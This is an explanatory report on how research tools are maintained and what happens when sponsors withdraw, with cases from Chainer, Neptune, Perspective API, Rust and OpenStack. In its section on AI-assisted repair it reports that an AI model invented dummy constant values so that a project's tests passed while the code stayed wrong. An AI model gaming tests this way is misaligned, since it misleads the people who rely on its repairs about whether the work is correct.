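# Who maintains research tools: companies, governments, foundations and volunteers, and what happens when a sponsor withdraws

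## What does it take to keep a research tool working, and who can do it?

Research software is the code that scientists write to run experiments and analyse the results. In AI research it includes frameworks for building neural networks, libraries for looking inside them, and programs for running evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many groups share the same few tools, usually free of charge. Each tool still needs a maintainer, the person or organisation that reviews changes, fixes faults and publishes new versions. The sponsor provides most of the money or staff time for this work.

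### Why untouched software stops working

Even if a program stays the same for ten years, the software beneath it changes. For this reason, Konrad Hinsen, a researcher at the French research centre CNRS, objects to the phrase "software rot" in *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017). He compares the program to a sound house in an earthquake. Operating systems and compilers are at the bottom. General scientific libraries such as NumPy, which does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, sit above them, followed by the tools of a single discipline and, at the top, the scripts that one project needs. Code in each layer relies on all the layers below, so a change low down can break programs whose developers never heard of it.

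*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 6,883 Python projects whose tests passed with the packages available when the developers wrote the code. They then moved Python and the packages forward to July 2025 without changing the code, and at least one test failed in 2,535 projects, or 36.8%. One of these was a program for checking files of genetic data. It added rows to a table with `append`, a command that newer versions of the data library pandas no longer include, and the repair was to use `concat` instead. The experiment is a little harsh because the researchers removed any limits the developers had set on package versions. A project that keeps its old packages will go on working for as long as those packages still install.

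Research tools also have to keep up with changes in hardware. PyTorch, the framework in which most AI researchers build their models, comes in ready-made builds for particular chips. According to PyTorch's *Notice*, the builds for three older generations of Nvidia chips end with version 2.15. The maintainers' choices in such matters were partly limited by other software. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that an earlier cut was made because cuDNN, an underlying library, had dropped the Volta generation, and PyTorch could not update cuDNN while it kept Volta.

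Evaluations of commercial AI models also depend on the model itself, which nobody outside the company can copy. It runs on the company's computers, and researchers send it requests over the internet. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models that the company retired during 2026. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. The form of the requests also changes. Researchers have long set a model's "temperature", which governs how random its answers are, but in the October 2026 version of the interface, a request that sets it returns an error. Fujii and colleagues had AI models attempt the repairs in their study, with the temperature at zero where they could set it. Their best performer was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired in June 2026, so nobody can now repeat that trial through Anthropic's own interface.

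According to Hinsen, little software is stable enough to build on, and there are no proven techniques for making a program tolerate changes in the software it depends on. Most developers therefore either accept that their code will be short-lived or repair it after each such change. Repair is the only workable option for a tool that many people share.

### From a reported fault to a new version

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, once had a fault in how its log files handled scores of "not a number", the value a computer returns for zero divided by zero. The fault mattered because the log is the researcher's record of what the model did.

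The work starts when somebody reports a fault by filing an "issue" on the project's public page, in this case number 834. A maintainer tries to reproduce the fault by running an evaluation that yields such a score. Then the maintainer or a stranger writes a repair as one or more commits, each a recorded set of changes to the code. The author submits these as a pull request, which a maintainer must review before the changes enter the code. The reviewer checks whether the repair deals with the cause and whether anybody's work depends on the old behaviour, and often sends it back for another attempt.

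The UK AI Security Institute's package page, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), has instructions for contributors on running automatic style checks and a test suite. Passing them is weaker evidence that the software works than it appears. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hejderup and Gousios planted many faults in the packages that Java projects use and found substantial gaps in what the projects' own tests could detect.

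Finally, a maintainer numbers the new version, describes the changes and uploads it to the index from which users install it. Safety CLI's copy of Inspect's change log lists the fix for issue 834 among other changes, several of which adapt Inspect to the interface of the AI company Mistral. Inspect's maintainers published 116 versions in the year to 26 September 2026. Each new version can create work for others. Meridian Labs released six versions of its Inspect add-on within three weeks of September 2025, one of them only to require a newer version of Inspect (Meridian Labs, 2026).

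Most individual repairs are small. Of 100 of the broken projects, 64 took an experienced programmer working with Fujii and colleagues under 15 minutes to fix and another 30 took up to an hour, with the median repair changing two lines of code. The researchers had excluded projects that would take more than two hours, so the true average repair time is higher. Maintenance is expensive because the repairs never end and someone who knows the code has to be available for each one.

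AI agents can take over part of the labour. On those 100 projects, Claude Sonnet 4 got the tests to pass in 99. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on a harder task, repairing 193 whole projects that had stopped working on a modern version of Python. The best system restored 51.8% of them. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so these rates are best treated as lower bounds. However, a repair can pass the tests and still be wrong. In one project, Claude Sonnet 4 could not find where a library had moved certain constants, so it made up dummy values, and the tests passed. *RepoRescue* also looked closely at 34 unmaintained libraries whose tests passed after the AI repair. Of these, 22 worked in realistic use, and only 12 both survived a targeted search for bugs and had a patch that addressed the original failure. In a tool that produces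 scientific measurements, a repair that passes the tests but returns wrong numbers is worse than a crash. AI repair therefore still requires someone to take responsibility for the result and someone with the right to publish it.

### What an open-source licence leaves out

An open-source licence lets anyone use, copy and change a tool's code. A company that loses interest cannot take back the versions it has already released, but the licence doesn't require anyone to fix problems in the code.

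*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) distinguishes access rights, the freedom to use, copy and change a technology, from control rights, the power to decide its future, including which changes to accept. If a bakery publishes the recipe for a loaf, anyone can bake, sell or alter it, but only the bakery decides what it sells under that name. If the bakery closes, everyone still has the recipe, but its staff no longer do the baking. PyTorch has been open to all for nearly its whole history, yet for years only Meta employees could give a change final approval. Control doesn't require a written rule either. Guido van Rossum long steered the Python language because he had created it.

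Users of a neglected tool can always fork it, making an independent copy for others to develop. Lin and colleagues studied 47 Python libraries that other software still relied on after maintenance had stopped. People had created 2,851 forks, but no single fork had replaced the original maintainer. Users had to choose among partly maintained copies, and many seem to have stayed with the original. One library, requests-html, has had no new version since 2019 but is still downloaded over a million times a month. The sample excludes libraries where a new maintainer took over the original, so it cannot show how often rescues succeed, only that high demand and a permissive licence are not enough to produce one.

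### What a sponsor can withdraw

Sponsor withdrawal means that a sponsor ends or sharply cuts its support, whether or not the code stays public. The support has several parts, and a sponsor can withdraw some while keeping others.

Salaries are the most visible part of keeping a research tool working. When a company moves its engineers to another project, the code stays in place but bug reports pile up. Someone must also have the right to accept changes, which is separate from funding. A company may stop paying for work on a tool but keep the only accounts that can approve pull requests, in which case outsiders may write fixes that nobody merges. It may also hand over approval while its staff continue to work on the tool.

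A tool's name also matters, because Python users install a tool by typing its package name, and the package index sends them whatever the holder of that name last uploaded. People who fork the tool have to pick a new name unless the holder gives up the old one. If the name changes, every project that lists the old one as a dependency must update its list. That probably explains much of the scatter that Lin and colleagues found.

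Someone also has to pay for computing and hosting, including the machines that test each change and the site that holds the documentation. In *What Makes Research Software Sustainable?* (2019), a set of interviews with people who build such software, one engineer expected a tool to last only as long as its server, because nobody would bother to rebuild it on another machine. Users of a hosted service, which runs entirely on its owner's computers, have no copy of the code to run if the service shuts down.

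No sponsor can sign over the unwritten knowledge of why an odd line of code exists, who depends on it, and what went wrong the last time somebody removed it. Dey, Fitzgerald and Daniel (2024), in *CROSS*, point out that ordinary employers have procedures for passing on a departing employee's work and that open-source projects often have none. If the people leave and nobody takes over their work, the tool is abandoned, and users can still download it but nobody repairs or updates it.

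### Four kinds of maintainer

Few others can put as many salaried engineers on a tool as companies can. Meta's staff have made over 70% of all commits to PyTorch. The usual worry is that the company's interests will diverge from the users'. Yue and Nagle note that while Meta alone governed PyTorch, it could have unilaterally ended support for technology that other firms had built to work with PyTorch.

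Supporters of a government institute expect it to serve the whole field because it has no product to sell. The UK AI Security Institute says that it shares its evaluation software to make the same work easier for others, and that it intends to keep its guidance up to date. The weakness of such an institute is its budget, because government money generally comes for a fixed term, as Katz, Carver and colleagues (2021) warn in *Addressing Research Software Sustainability via Institutes*. They were writing about institutes that promote good software practice, but a publicly funded maintainer faces the same limit.

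Foundations offer neutral governance, meaning that no single user or sponsor controls the body that makes decisions about a tool. Rival companies can then contribute without handing power to a competitor. But a foundation may employ few engineers. The Linux Foundation, which has housed PyTorch since 2022, mainly supplies marketing, conferences and administration. Smaller nonprofits often employ the people who write the code, but they are vulnerable to short-term funding, small teams and high turnover, which *PyPackIT* (2025) lists as problems for research software in general.

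Volunteers have no employer who can move them to other work, and many of them use the tool themselves, so they have a reason to care whether it runs. But they lack time. The Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026) describes much of the software beneath research and AI as the work of small teams or single people. Tidelift, a company whose business is paying maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them in 2024 and published the result as *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. In the survey behind Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% had quit a project and another 36% had considered it, most often because life or other work came first. People who have left for good are the least likely to answer such a survey, so the share who quit may well be higher.

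Few tools fit under just one of these headings, because different parties often own, fund and maintain them. A foundation governs PyTorch, while Meta pays many of the people who write it. The UK government's institute owns Inspect, and Meridian Labs maintains an add-on that some Inspect users need. The split can be even wider in universities. Katz and colleagues describe much research software as the side work of graduate students and postdocs, who move on. A university may own such a tool while a grant pays for it. When the grant ends, the postdoc soon leaves, and the university owns code that nobody there knows how to repair.

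## Why do companies pay for open tools, and why do they stop?

A company that pays engineers to work on a free tool gives the result to everybody, including its competitors. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines what companies hope to get in return, based on 43 AI tools they donated to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. It draws on the companies' pitches and press statements, a survey answered by maintainers of 16 of the tools, and interviews with ten maintainers and two foundation employees. The survey sample was small and included nobody from PyTorch, and Osborne had worked for the Linux Foundation as a contractor. All the companies had also chosen to give up control of a tool, so they probably wanted outside help more than most sponsors do.

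### What the company gets for its money

All 16 respondents said that attracting new contributors was important to them. A maintainer of ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for neural networks, said the company would have done the same work anyway and hoped a community would help with it. Outsiders often help less than companies hope. A maintainer of Kedro, a framework for organising data-science code, had turned down outsiders' pull requests because they were not good enough. The maintainer of Ludwig, a toolkit for building machine-learning models, told Osborne that outsiders needed mentoring before they became useful, and that the company had to spend time and money on it. If reviewing and teaching take longer than the outside work saves, sharing costs is no longer a reason to keep a tool open. A company that stops using the tool also loses this reason, because it no longer has development costs to share.

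Open tools also help with hiring. Engineers who work in public build a reputation that employers can check, and a company with a respected tool looks like a good place to work. Twelve of the 16 respondents said their company's reputation was an important reason for the donation. Reputation mattered most to start-ups and to firms not yet known for AI. The hiring benefit gives users little protection in a downturn, because a company that has stopped recruiting gets the least from the tool when it is looking for salaries to cut.

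Ten respondents wanted to influence industry standards. If most researchers build on a company's framework, the company can use their work without translating it first. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders that this was why PyTorch's popularity was valuable, and maintainers of two other tools guessed that Meta had donated PyTorch to beat TensorFlow, Google's framework. Once a rival's tool has clearly won, a sponsor has little reason to keep paying for its own. Winning can also weaken the motive, because other companies then depend on the tool and may maintain it themselves.

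Finally, a free tool can raise demand for something the company sells. A chip maker sells more chips if popular frameworks run well on them. Kedro came from a consultancy whose clients asked whether they would be left with unmaintained code if the Kedro team disappeared. One maintainer suspected that this pressure from clients was the only reason senior managers agreed to make Kedro open source. This motive lasts as long as the company sells the product and its customers use the tool. If the consultancy's clients moved to another framework, Kedro would no longer help to win their business.

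### How the support ends

A company may stop supporting a popular tool that works well because its strategy changes and managers move the money and engineers to other projects. A company that has to cut its wage bill quickly may also lay off a tool's maintainers without evaluating the tool. Mozilla laid off some of its developers of the Rust programming language in this way in 2020.

Some tools depend on one employee who keeps arguing for them. In Osborne's survey, six of the 16 respondents said that developers had driven the decision to donate, seven credited managers, and two credited people with both roles. Ludwig's maintainer, who called the tool his "baby", donated it so that it would survive a reorganisation and his departure. If he had resigned without donating it, users might have noticed nothing until their bug reports went unanswered. A resignation is harder to see coming than a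 shutdown because the company has no reason to announce what it means for the tool.

A sponsor can also switch to a rival tool, or sell itself to a buyer that wants its staff and technology but not its customers. Preferred Networks switched in 2019, the company behind Neptune sold itself to OpenAI in a deal announced in 2025, and the two decisions affected users very differently.

### Chainer, a framework whose sponsor moved to PyTorch

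Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, released the neural-network framework Chainer in June 2015. At the time, researchers typically had to describe a whole network before running any data through it. Chainer built the network as the program ran, which its developers called "define-by-run". Researchers could use ordinary loops and conditions, and inspect values at the line where something went wrong. The developers originally meant the approach for language, where the shape of the computation can differ from one sentence to the next, but it also suited other networks. PyTorch and other major frameworks adopted it.

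In December 2019, Preferred Networks (2019) announced that it would move its research to PyTorch. It said that frameworks had matured and that having its own no longer gave a company an edge. According to Chainer (2019), the designs of the main frameworks were converging, and the team preferred to support one with more users rather than develop another with similar goals. So Chainer's central idea had become the standard, which removed much of the reason to pay for Chainer. Preferred Networks was funding its own framework while Facebook and many others shared the work on a similar one. The company was also developing a chip, MN-Core, and planned to make PyTorch run on it.

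Preferred Networks gave users no advance notice that it would stop adding features to Chainer. It released version 7, the last major version, on the day of the announcement. But it had promised to keep fixing bugs, and it was still publishing minor versions in January 2022, more than two years later. Users already had the code, so they could keep running it without exporting anything. The company also supplied a guide and a software library for moving projects to PyTorch.

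Users lost future development of Chainer and its companion packages for computer vision, chemistry and reinforcement learning. Preferred Networks kept developing CuPy, which it had written to run Chainer's calculations on graphics chips, because other communities had adopted CuPy for their own work.

Preferred Networks did much of the rebuilding itself. In May 2020, it released a library that gave PyTorch users several popular Chainer functions, including automatic backups for training spread over many machines (Preferred Networks, 2020). It also planned a PyTorch version of Chainer's reinforcement-learning package. Preferred Networks' *Deep Learning Frameworks* lists such a package, along with features the company later contributed to PyTorch itself. The withdrawal was unusually gentle, probably in good part out of self-interest. The company had years of its own Chainer code to convert,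 so it needed the guide and the missing functions as much as anyone.

### Why a company can still be the best maintainer

The new library is also a good example of what a company does well. It grew out of feedback during Preferred Networks' move to PyTorch, when people who had used Chainer for years found out what they missed from it. Daily use exposes faults that a test suite does not cover. If a fault holds up an employee's experiment, the employer is already losing money, and it has salaried engineers who can fix the fault that week. A doctoral student who meets the same fault may work around it and stop using the tool once the paper is finished.

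Outsiders rarely replace this work. A maintainer of Elyra, a tool for building machine-learning workflows, told Osborne that in every project he had seen, the main inventors still drove development after the move to open governance, and newcomers mostly contributed feedback.

Company-funded tools are vulnerable because a company that stops using a tool tends to stop paying people to develop it. When Preferred Networks moved its researchers to PyTorch, Chainer lost paid development and its most demanding users at the same time. For anyone choosing a company's tool, whether the company's own staff rely on it for current work is probably a better guide to the next few years than how many engineers the company assigns to it today.

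However, a company's heavy use of a tool does not always keep the tool available to others. OpenAI relied on Neptune so much that it bought the business, and all other users lost the service.

### Neptune, a service that customers could not copy

Neptune was an experiment tracker. It stored measurements that researchers' programs sent while training a model, such as the model's error after each step, and drew charts for comparing runs. According to its website, it had more than 60,000 users among AI researchers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On 3 December 2025 its founder announced the company's sale to OpenAI in *We are joining OpenAI* (Niedźwiedź, 2025). Neptune had already worked closely with OpenAI on a dashboard for teams that train large models. It would continue that work inside OpenAI and close its service to everyone else.

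Neptune (2025) gave customers of its hosted service three months' notice of a shutdown set for 5 March 2026. It stopped accepting new users at once and promised customers refunds for unused time they had paid for. Customers could download their records with an export program and load them into another tracker. Neptune warned that an export could take days or even weeks, so a laboratory that started in the last week of February might not have finished before the shutdown.

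Neptune's service ended on 6 March, according to its *Service shutdown overview*. The company then permanently deleted everything left on its computers, including measurements, logs, uploaded files and dashboards. It had promised not to pass customers' content to OpenAI, which protected their privacy but meant that OpenAI had no copy. Any published paper that links to a Neptune dashboard as evidence now has a dead link.

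Competitors took in Neptune's users, but nobody rebuilt Neptune itself. Neptune published instructions for moving to several competitors, including Comet, ZenML and Lightning AI. It added a guide for another, GoodSeed, only on 17 February, 16 days before the planned shutdown. The makers of Pluto, an open-source tracker, advertised on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator that researchers could record each run in both Neptune and Pluto and check that the results matched before switching. A laboratory that acted in time could replace Neptune with one of its many competitors, but laboratories that did not act permanently lost their records.

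Chainer's users never faced such a deadline. A group in the middle of a project could finish its work on the old version and move later, or never. If enough groups had wanted new features, they could have forked the code. Customers of Neptune's hosted service didn't have these options. The company had public code repositories, which it made read-only, but a program for sending measurements to Neptune is of little use without a server to receive them.

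Some customers ran Neptune on their own computers. They already had the software and their data, but the company told them to download the program files before it deleted the originals on 8 March, and they had to discuss licences and support with it individually. A working copy gives a customer more time to move to another tool, but without a licence to change the software, the customer cannot legally turn it into a maintained successor.

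### Perspective API, a measuring instrument that is about to disappear

Users who leave an experiment tracker mostly need their own records back. A hosted service that produces measurements is harder to leave, because the measurements depend on a model that users never receive. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered one such service, Perspective API, for free since 2017. A researcher sends it a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion.

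In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, mostly by scoring the models' output. Another 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data. Perspective could therefore influence both a model's training data and its later safety score.

Researchers had good reasons to use a company's tool. Perspective was free, covered 18 languages, answered within a tenth of a second and could handle very large studies. Hartmann and colleagues strongly criticize its validity, but they also report that it detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic conditions, though still very poorly. They argue that researchers had the technical ability to build an alternative but were held back by how little credit the field gives for infrastructure work. A free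 service from Google is unlikely to have made that work seem more urgent.

Jigsaw is closing the service for strategic reasons. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the team is "setting our sights on new challenges" as AI develops. The service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration. It handled requests for access until February, so users had at least ten months to prepare, over three times as long as Neptune's customers. But they can take less with them, because they cannot download the model that produces the scores. They can only keep the scores they have already received and collect more until the last day.

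The lack of a copy caused trouble well before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time to keep up with new slurs and coded language, and users could not stay on an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers ran RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, through a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number counted as toxic by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. If Jigsaw had published each version of its model, researchers could have used the old one to check whether a difference between two studies came from the language models or from a change in Jigsaw's model. After December, nobody outside Google will be able to run any version.

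Hartmann and colleagues saved what outsiders could access by collecting and publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the collection to study Perspective's biases or to compare its scores with a new classifier's on the same texts. They could also train a model to imitate the scores, though it would make its own mistakes. But the collection won't include text from a language model released in 2027, and nobody will be able to score that text with Perspective to compare the model with older ones.

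## What happens to a tool when its main sponsor leaves?

The histories of Chainer and Neptune show what users lose when a sponsor leaves, but not how much development stops. Two researchers have measured this for Rust, a programming language that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, sponsored for about a decade.

### Rust after Mozilla's layoffs

A Mozilla employee started Rust in 2006 as a personal project. Mozilla began paying developers to work on it in 2009, hoping that a language that prevents common memory errors would help it build a better browser. When version 1.0 came out in 2015, Mozilla had a core team of nine working on Rust, and 30 to 40 developers from its other teams also contributed. On 11 August 2020, with its revenue under pressure, Mozilla announced that it would lay off about 250 people, including many who worked on Rust.

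Németh and Wachs (2025), in *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, studied what followed, using data on nearly 30,000 developers and 40,000 Rust projects from 2015 to 2022. Their main analysis covers the 110 weeks from January 2019 to 8 February 2021, in which 25,413 developers made almost two million commits to 24,245 libraries. They removed automated accounts and anyone with only one commit.

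Their method, an event study, compares what happened after a sudden event with what the earlier trend would have led one to expect. They fitted this equation to the weekly counts:

log(commits) = a + b₁t + b₂P + b₃tP + m

Here t is the number of weeks before or after the layoffs, and P is 0 before them and 1 afterwards. The term m adjusts for the month, since people write less code at Christmas and in summer. Because the equation uses logarithms, b₁ is roughly the percentage growth per week before the layoffs. The coefficient b₂ measures any sudden jump, and b₃ measures any lasting change in growth.

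Weekly commits to Rust dropped by 9% at once. Their growth then slowed from about 0.9% a week to about 0.3%, which over a year means growing by about 17% instead of nearly 60%. After 20 weeks, the drop and the slower growth together had left commits roughly a fifth below the old trend. Pull requests fell by about 13% at once, but their growth did not slow measurably afterwards. Rust was still growing, so it was far from abandoned.

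### Who stayed, and who never arrived

Commits from Mozilla's developers recovered fastest. They fell by about half in August and were back on trend within 20 weeks. Németh and Wachs suggest that enough companies used Rust by then to hire many of the laid-off developers. Rust's rules also helped. According to the Rust Core Team's *Laying the foundation for Rust's future* (2020), membership of a Rust team belongs to the individual, not the employer, so laid-off developers could still review and approve changes.

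The lasting effect of the layoffs was fewer newcomers. After 20 weeks, the numbers of first-time Rust committers and new projects were both more than 20% below trend. Departures and abandoned projects did not rise significantly, so a maintainer who tracked only departures would have seen little effect.

Németh and Wachs also sorted developers by how closely they had worked with Mozilla's staff. They counted two developers as collaborators if each had made at least four commits to the same project. Commits by direct collaborators of Mozilla developers fell by about 17% and then stayed roughly level, while commits by developers three or more steps away in this network of collaborators fell by about 27% and kept falling. Németh and Wachs conclude that the layoffs discouraged people on the edge of the community most.

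This comparison is less reliable than the overall figures because the groups include only people who joined before the layoffs. Until August 2020, newcomers added commits to the outermost group, which grew by about 1.1% a week. After that, nobody could join the group but people kept leaving as usual, so it would have fallen below its earlier trend even if Mozilla had kept all its staff. Direct collaborators had grown by only 0.3% a week, so excluding newcomers affected that group less. The overall figures don't have this problem because they include people who joined later.

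The researchers also compared people who committed code mostly during office hours with those who did so mostly in the evenings and at weekends, as a rough way to separate paid work from volunteering. They report that the layoffs discouraged both groups about equally. In their regressions, however, growth slowed significantly only in the evening and weekend group, so it is still unclear whether the layoffs affected both equally.

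### A sponsor that made 1.1% of the commits

In the first half of 2020, the 92 Mozilla developers whom Németh and Wachs could identify from work email addresses made only 1.1% of all commits to Rust libraries. If all of them had stopped, commits would have fallen by about 1%. Commits fell by 9%, even though the Mozilla group kept up about half of its work. More than eight of the nine percentage points must therefore have come from people with no visible tie to Mozilla.

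Some of the developers not identified as Mozilla employees may have been employees who always used a personal address. The Rust Core Team noted that many Mozilla employees in Rust's leadership contributed in their own time. But if the unidentified employees cut back as much as the identified ones did, they could explain the whole drop only if Mozilla's true share of commits was about 18%, which is hard to believe for a language with 25,000 developers.

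Mozilla's people may also have mattered more than their commit count suggests. They made 1.7% of the commits to the most-downloaded tenth of libraries, so they worked more than average on code that many others needed. When the reviewer of such a library loses their job, other people's pull requests wait, and some of those contributors move on. The fall in pull requests fits this explanation, but the researchers did not measure how long reviews took.

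Németh and Wachs think Mozilla's support was a signal of stability. Someone who learns a new language and builds on it may be committing years of work, and cannot easily tell whether the language will last. If a respected company is paying for it, it probably won't vanish overnight. Németh and Wachs call such a company an "anchor sponsor", after the large stores in shopping centres that draw in the customers smaller shops depend on. Developers who already know the code and the people have better information and need the signal less.

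They tested whether a signal could produce this pattern by building an agent-based model, a simulation in which many imaginary developers follow simple rules. It starts with 5,000 developers, each with a level of interest drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. In each period, every developer has a 3% chance of introducing a candidate, who joins if their interest is above zero. Everyone's interest gets a bonus of 1 until the sponsor leaves, halfway through the 100 periods. Interest also grows the longer a developer stays. Developers leave if their interest falls below zero, and another 1% leave at random in each period.

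With these settings, about 84% of candidates join while the sponsor is there and 50% join after it leaves. Most long-standing developers stay because they have built up enough interest to continue without the bonus. So a signal alone could be enough to cause a slowdown like Rust's. The model is not evidence that this happened, because the researchers wrote both the bonus and the growing commitment into the rules and did not estimate their size from Rust's data.

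### Other reasons why growth might have slowed

Németh and Wachs do not discuss the pandemic, though the layoffs came five months into the worst of its disruption. If people stuck at home in the spring of 2020 wrote more code than usual, the trend before August was steeper than normal, and a return to normal in the autumn would look like damage from the layoffs. Adjusting for the month cannot correct for this, because no earlier spring had a lockdown. Rust may also have been maturing. Few languages can keep growing by nearly 60% a year, and when a language is running out of new users, fewer people also arrive without more people leaving.

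A pandemic or a maturing market would usually slow growth gradually, so the sudden drop in August is harder to explain in these ways. But because the researchers chose the date of the break in advance, their equation would attribute some of the slowdown to August even if it had begun in June. *Mozilla Layoffs* (2020), a blogger's collection of news reports, also includes one from January 2020 about Mozilla laying off some 70 employees. If that news had already put off some newcomers, the study would underestimate the total effect of Mozilla's retreat.

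The study can't test these explanations because it doesn't compare Rust with another language over the same months, such as Go, whose sponsor, Google, stayed. The most direct test of the signal would be interviews with people who considered Rust in late 2020 and chose something else, but the study has none. There is a little evidence of worry at the time. In a thread on Rust's developer forum called *I am interested in keeping Rust alive. What can I do?*, one reply said that some fear and doubt was normal and that even project members at Mozilla did not yet have a full picture. But people who post there are already committed to Rust, so the thread is weak evidence of how newcomers felt.

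The drop is probably real, and the loss of Mozilla's commits cannot explain it. It is much less certain how much of the drop came from losing Mozilla's public support as a signal. If that signal mattered, a sponsor's public exit can hurt a tool even when the sponsor's staff do very little of the work.

### How Rust replaced its sponsor

Rust had governed itself since version 1.0, five years before Mozilla cut the salaries, with Mozilla as its main financial and legal sponsor. By contrast, Meta gave up control of PyTorch, the subject of Yue and Nagle's study, in 2022 but kept paying its engineers.

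Rust governed itself, but it had no legal name, address or bank account of its own and couldn't sign a contract. A week after the layoffs, the Core Team and Mozilla announced that they would set up a foundation, which they had been looking into since the previous year. The project's infrastructure team had also spent two years finding more companies to support its computing, so that no single sponsor's exit could shut it down.

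The Rust Foundation opened in February 2021. According to its announcement, *Hello World!*, Mozilla handed over Rust's trademarks and crates.io, the index from which people download Rust libraries. Amazon Web Services, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla each took a seat on the board, and the Rust project filled five more. The companies committed to a budget of over a million dollars a year for two years. Németh and Wachs's detailed data end on the day of the announcement, so they cannot show whether the foundation brought newcomers back. In their longer series, which runs to 2022, growth was more gradual after the layoffs than before.

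Rust now has many more sponsors than it had under Mozilla. The Rust Foundation has nine members in its top tier, including OpenAI, which joined in June 2026, and Nvidia, which joined in September. Mozilla is still a member, but in a lower tier. The project still elects five directors to the foundation's board, two of whom took their seats in October 2026 (Rust Foundation, 2026). If any one of these companies left today, Rust would lose less of its support than it did in 2020.

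A long list of sponsors does not guarantee that anyone pays for routine maintenance. In *How to fund Rust contributors*, Beránek (2026) writes on behalf of Rust's funding team that volunteers still do a large fraction of the work and that only some contributors have funding. Burnout is one result, and complex features can take many years. Sponsors often want to pay for a particular new feature because its benefit to them is clear. Money for reviewing other people's changes or keeping the automatic tests running is much harder to find.

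The foundation started a fund for this work in June 2026. Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI are among the donors. *Announcing our first Maintainers in Residence* (Lorusso and Beránek, 2026) names the first six people the fund supports. One works full-time, three work half-time and two get about a day a week, or 2.9 full-time equivalents in total. This is only part of the paid labour, because many other maintainers have employers who let them work on Rust, but it is still a small number for a language that some of the world's richest companies rely on. One of the six will work on Clippy, a program that checks Rust code for common mistakes and has a backlog of about 300 pull requests.

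The funding team also found that money can arrive too late. It had planned to match the most understaffed teams with maintainers who wanted funding. But some of those teams had essentially no active members left, which Lorusso and Beránek say makes it hard to bring in even willing new contributors.

### When a project loses its main developers

Rust kept most of its people after losing its sponsor. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied projects whose people left. They started with the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They then removed unsuitable ones, such as books and projects with too little history, which left 1,932.

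The researchers estimated each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. Their program works out who knows each file best based on who created it and who has changed it most, then finds the smallest group that covers at least half of the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person.

At some point, 315 of the projects (16%) lost all their core developers. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because at least one new core developer took over, and in 86% of those cases only one did. Of the new core developers, 64% took on the role within a year of the loss and another 23% in the second year. About half of the surviving projects relied only on people who had contributed before, and the others had help from newcomers.

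The true survival rate may be lower. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if somebody else committed to the project at least a year after the developer's last commit, which excluded projects where everyone stopped at the same time. They also removed projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained. So the 41% applies to popular projects that still had some activity after their main developers left.

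The researchers asked the new core developers why they had taken on the job and got 33 replies. Seventeen said they used the software themselves, the most common motive. One of them had been struggling with bugs in it while building their own products. Another 11 wanted to contribute to open source, and only five said they wanted to keep the project from dying. Few did it for pay. This suggests that the people most likely to rescue a tool are those who need it for their own work.

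In a survey of people who had become core developers, the most common source of help was friendly and active owners, named by 12 people. The most common difficulty was lack of time, which seven people mentioned. The second was getting access to the main repository, the official copy of the code. Five people had trouble with this because the owners, the only people who could grant access, were absent or had abandoned the project. Everyone surveyed overcame these difficulties, but the survey left out people who gave up, because they never became core developers.

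These figures measure the loss of people, whatever the reason, not how often a tool survives the loss of its sponsor. A tool can lose both at around the same time. Point Cloud Library, a large package for processing 3D data, lost the last of its six core developers in June 2015, and the nonprofit that had supported it had stopped updating its website in 2014. But when Rust's sponsor left, most of the people stayed, and a company can keep funding a tool after the tool's best engineer resigns. One respondent thought that a project could not be at risk because a company was behind it, but the company behind Chainer announced in December 2019 that it was moving to another framework.

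### How often companies leave a shared project

The best figures on withdrawal come from OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud computing services. *Commercial Participation in OpenStack* (Zhang, He and Zhou, 2022) counted 490 companies that contributed to the project between its launch and August 2018. Company employees made about 90% of the commits in each version. More than half of the companies that joined in a given version later withdrew.

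A fuller analysis, *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), found that about 12% of companies left from one version to the next. OpenStack published a new version roughly every six months, so if every company were equally likely to leave, half of any group would be gone in under three years. Companies that contributed more were more likely to stay, so OpenStack lost a smaller share of its work than of its companies. Companies most often left because they had either reached their commercial goals or failed to. A developer at one company explained that its attempt to build a public cloud had not worked out. *HPE and Cisco Moves Hurt OpenStack's Public Cloud Story* (Darrow, 2016) reports that two large backers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Cisco, were also cutting back their OpenStack cloud businesses.

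A project with a hundred contributing companies can lose a dozen small ones with little harm. Losing a company is more dangerous for the individual parts of a project, because a single company may do most of the work on about 70% of the projects within an OpenStack version. One of these was quark, a networking project that Rackspace launched in the seventh version. Quark has been inactive since Rackspace withdrew in the fifteenth. The number of companies contributing to OpenStack as a whole also fell, from 222 in the fourteenth version to 86 in the twenty-fourth.

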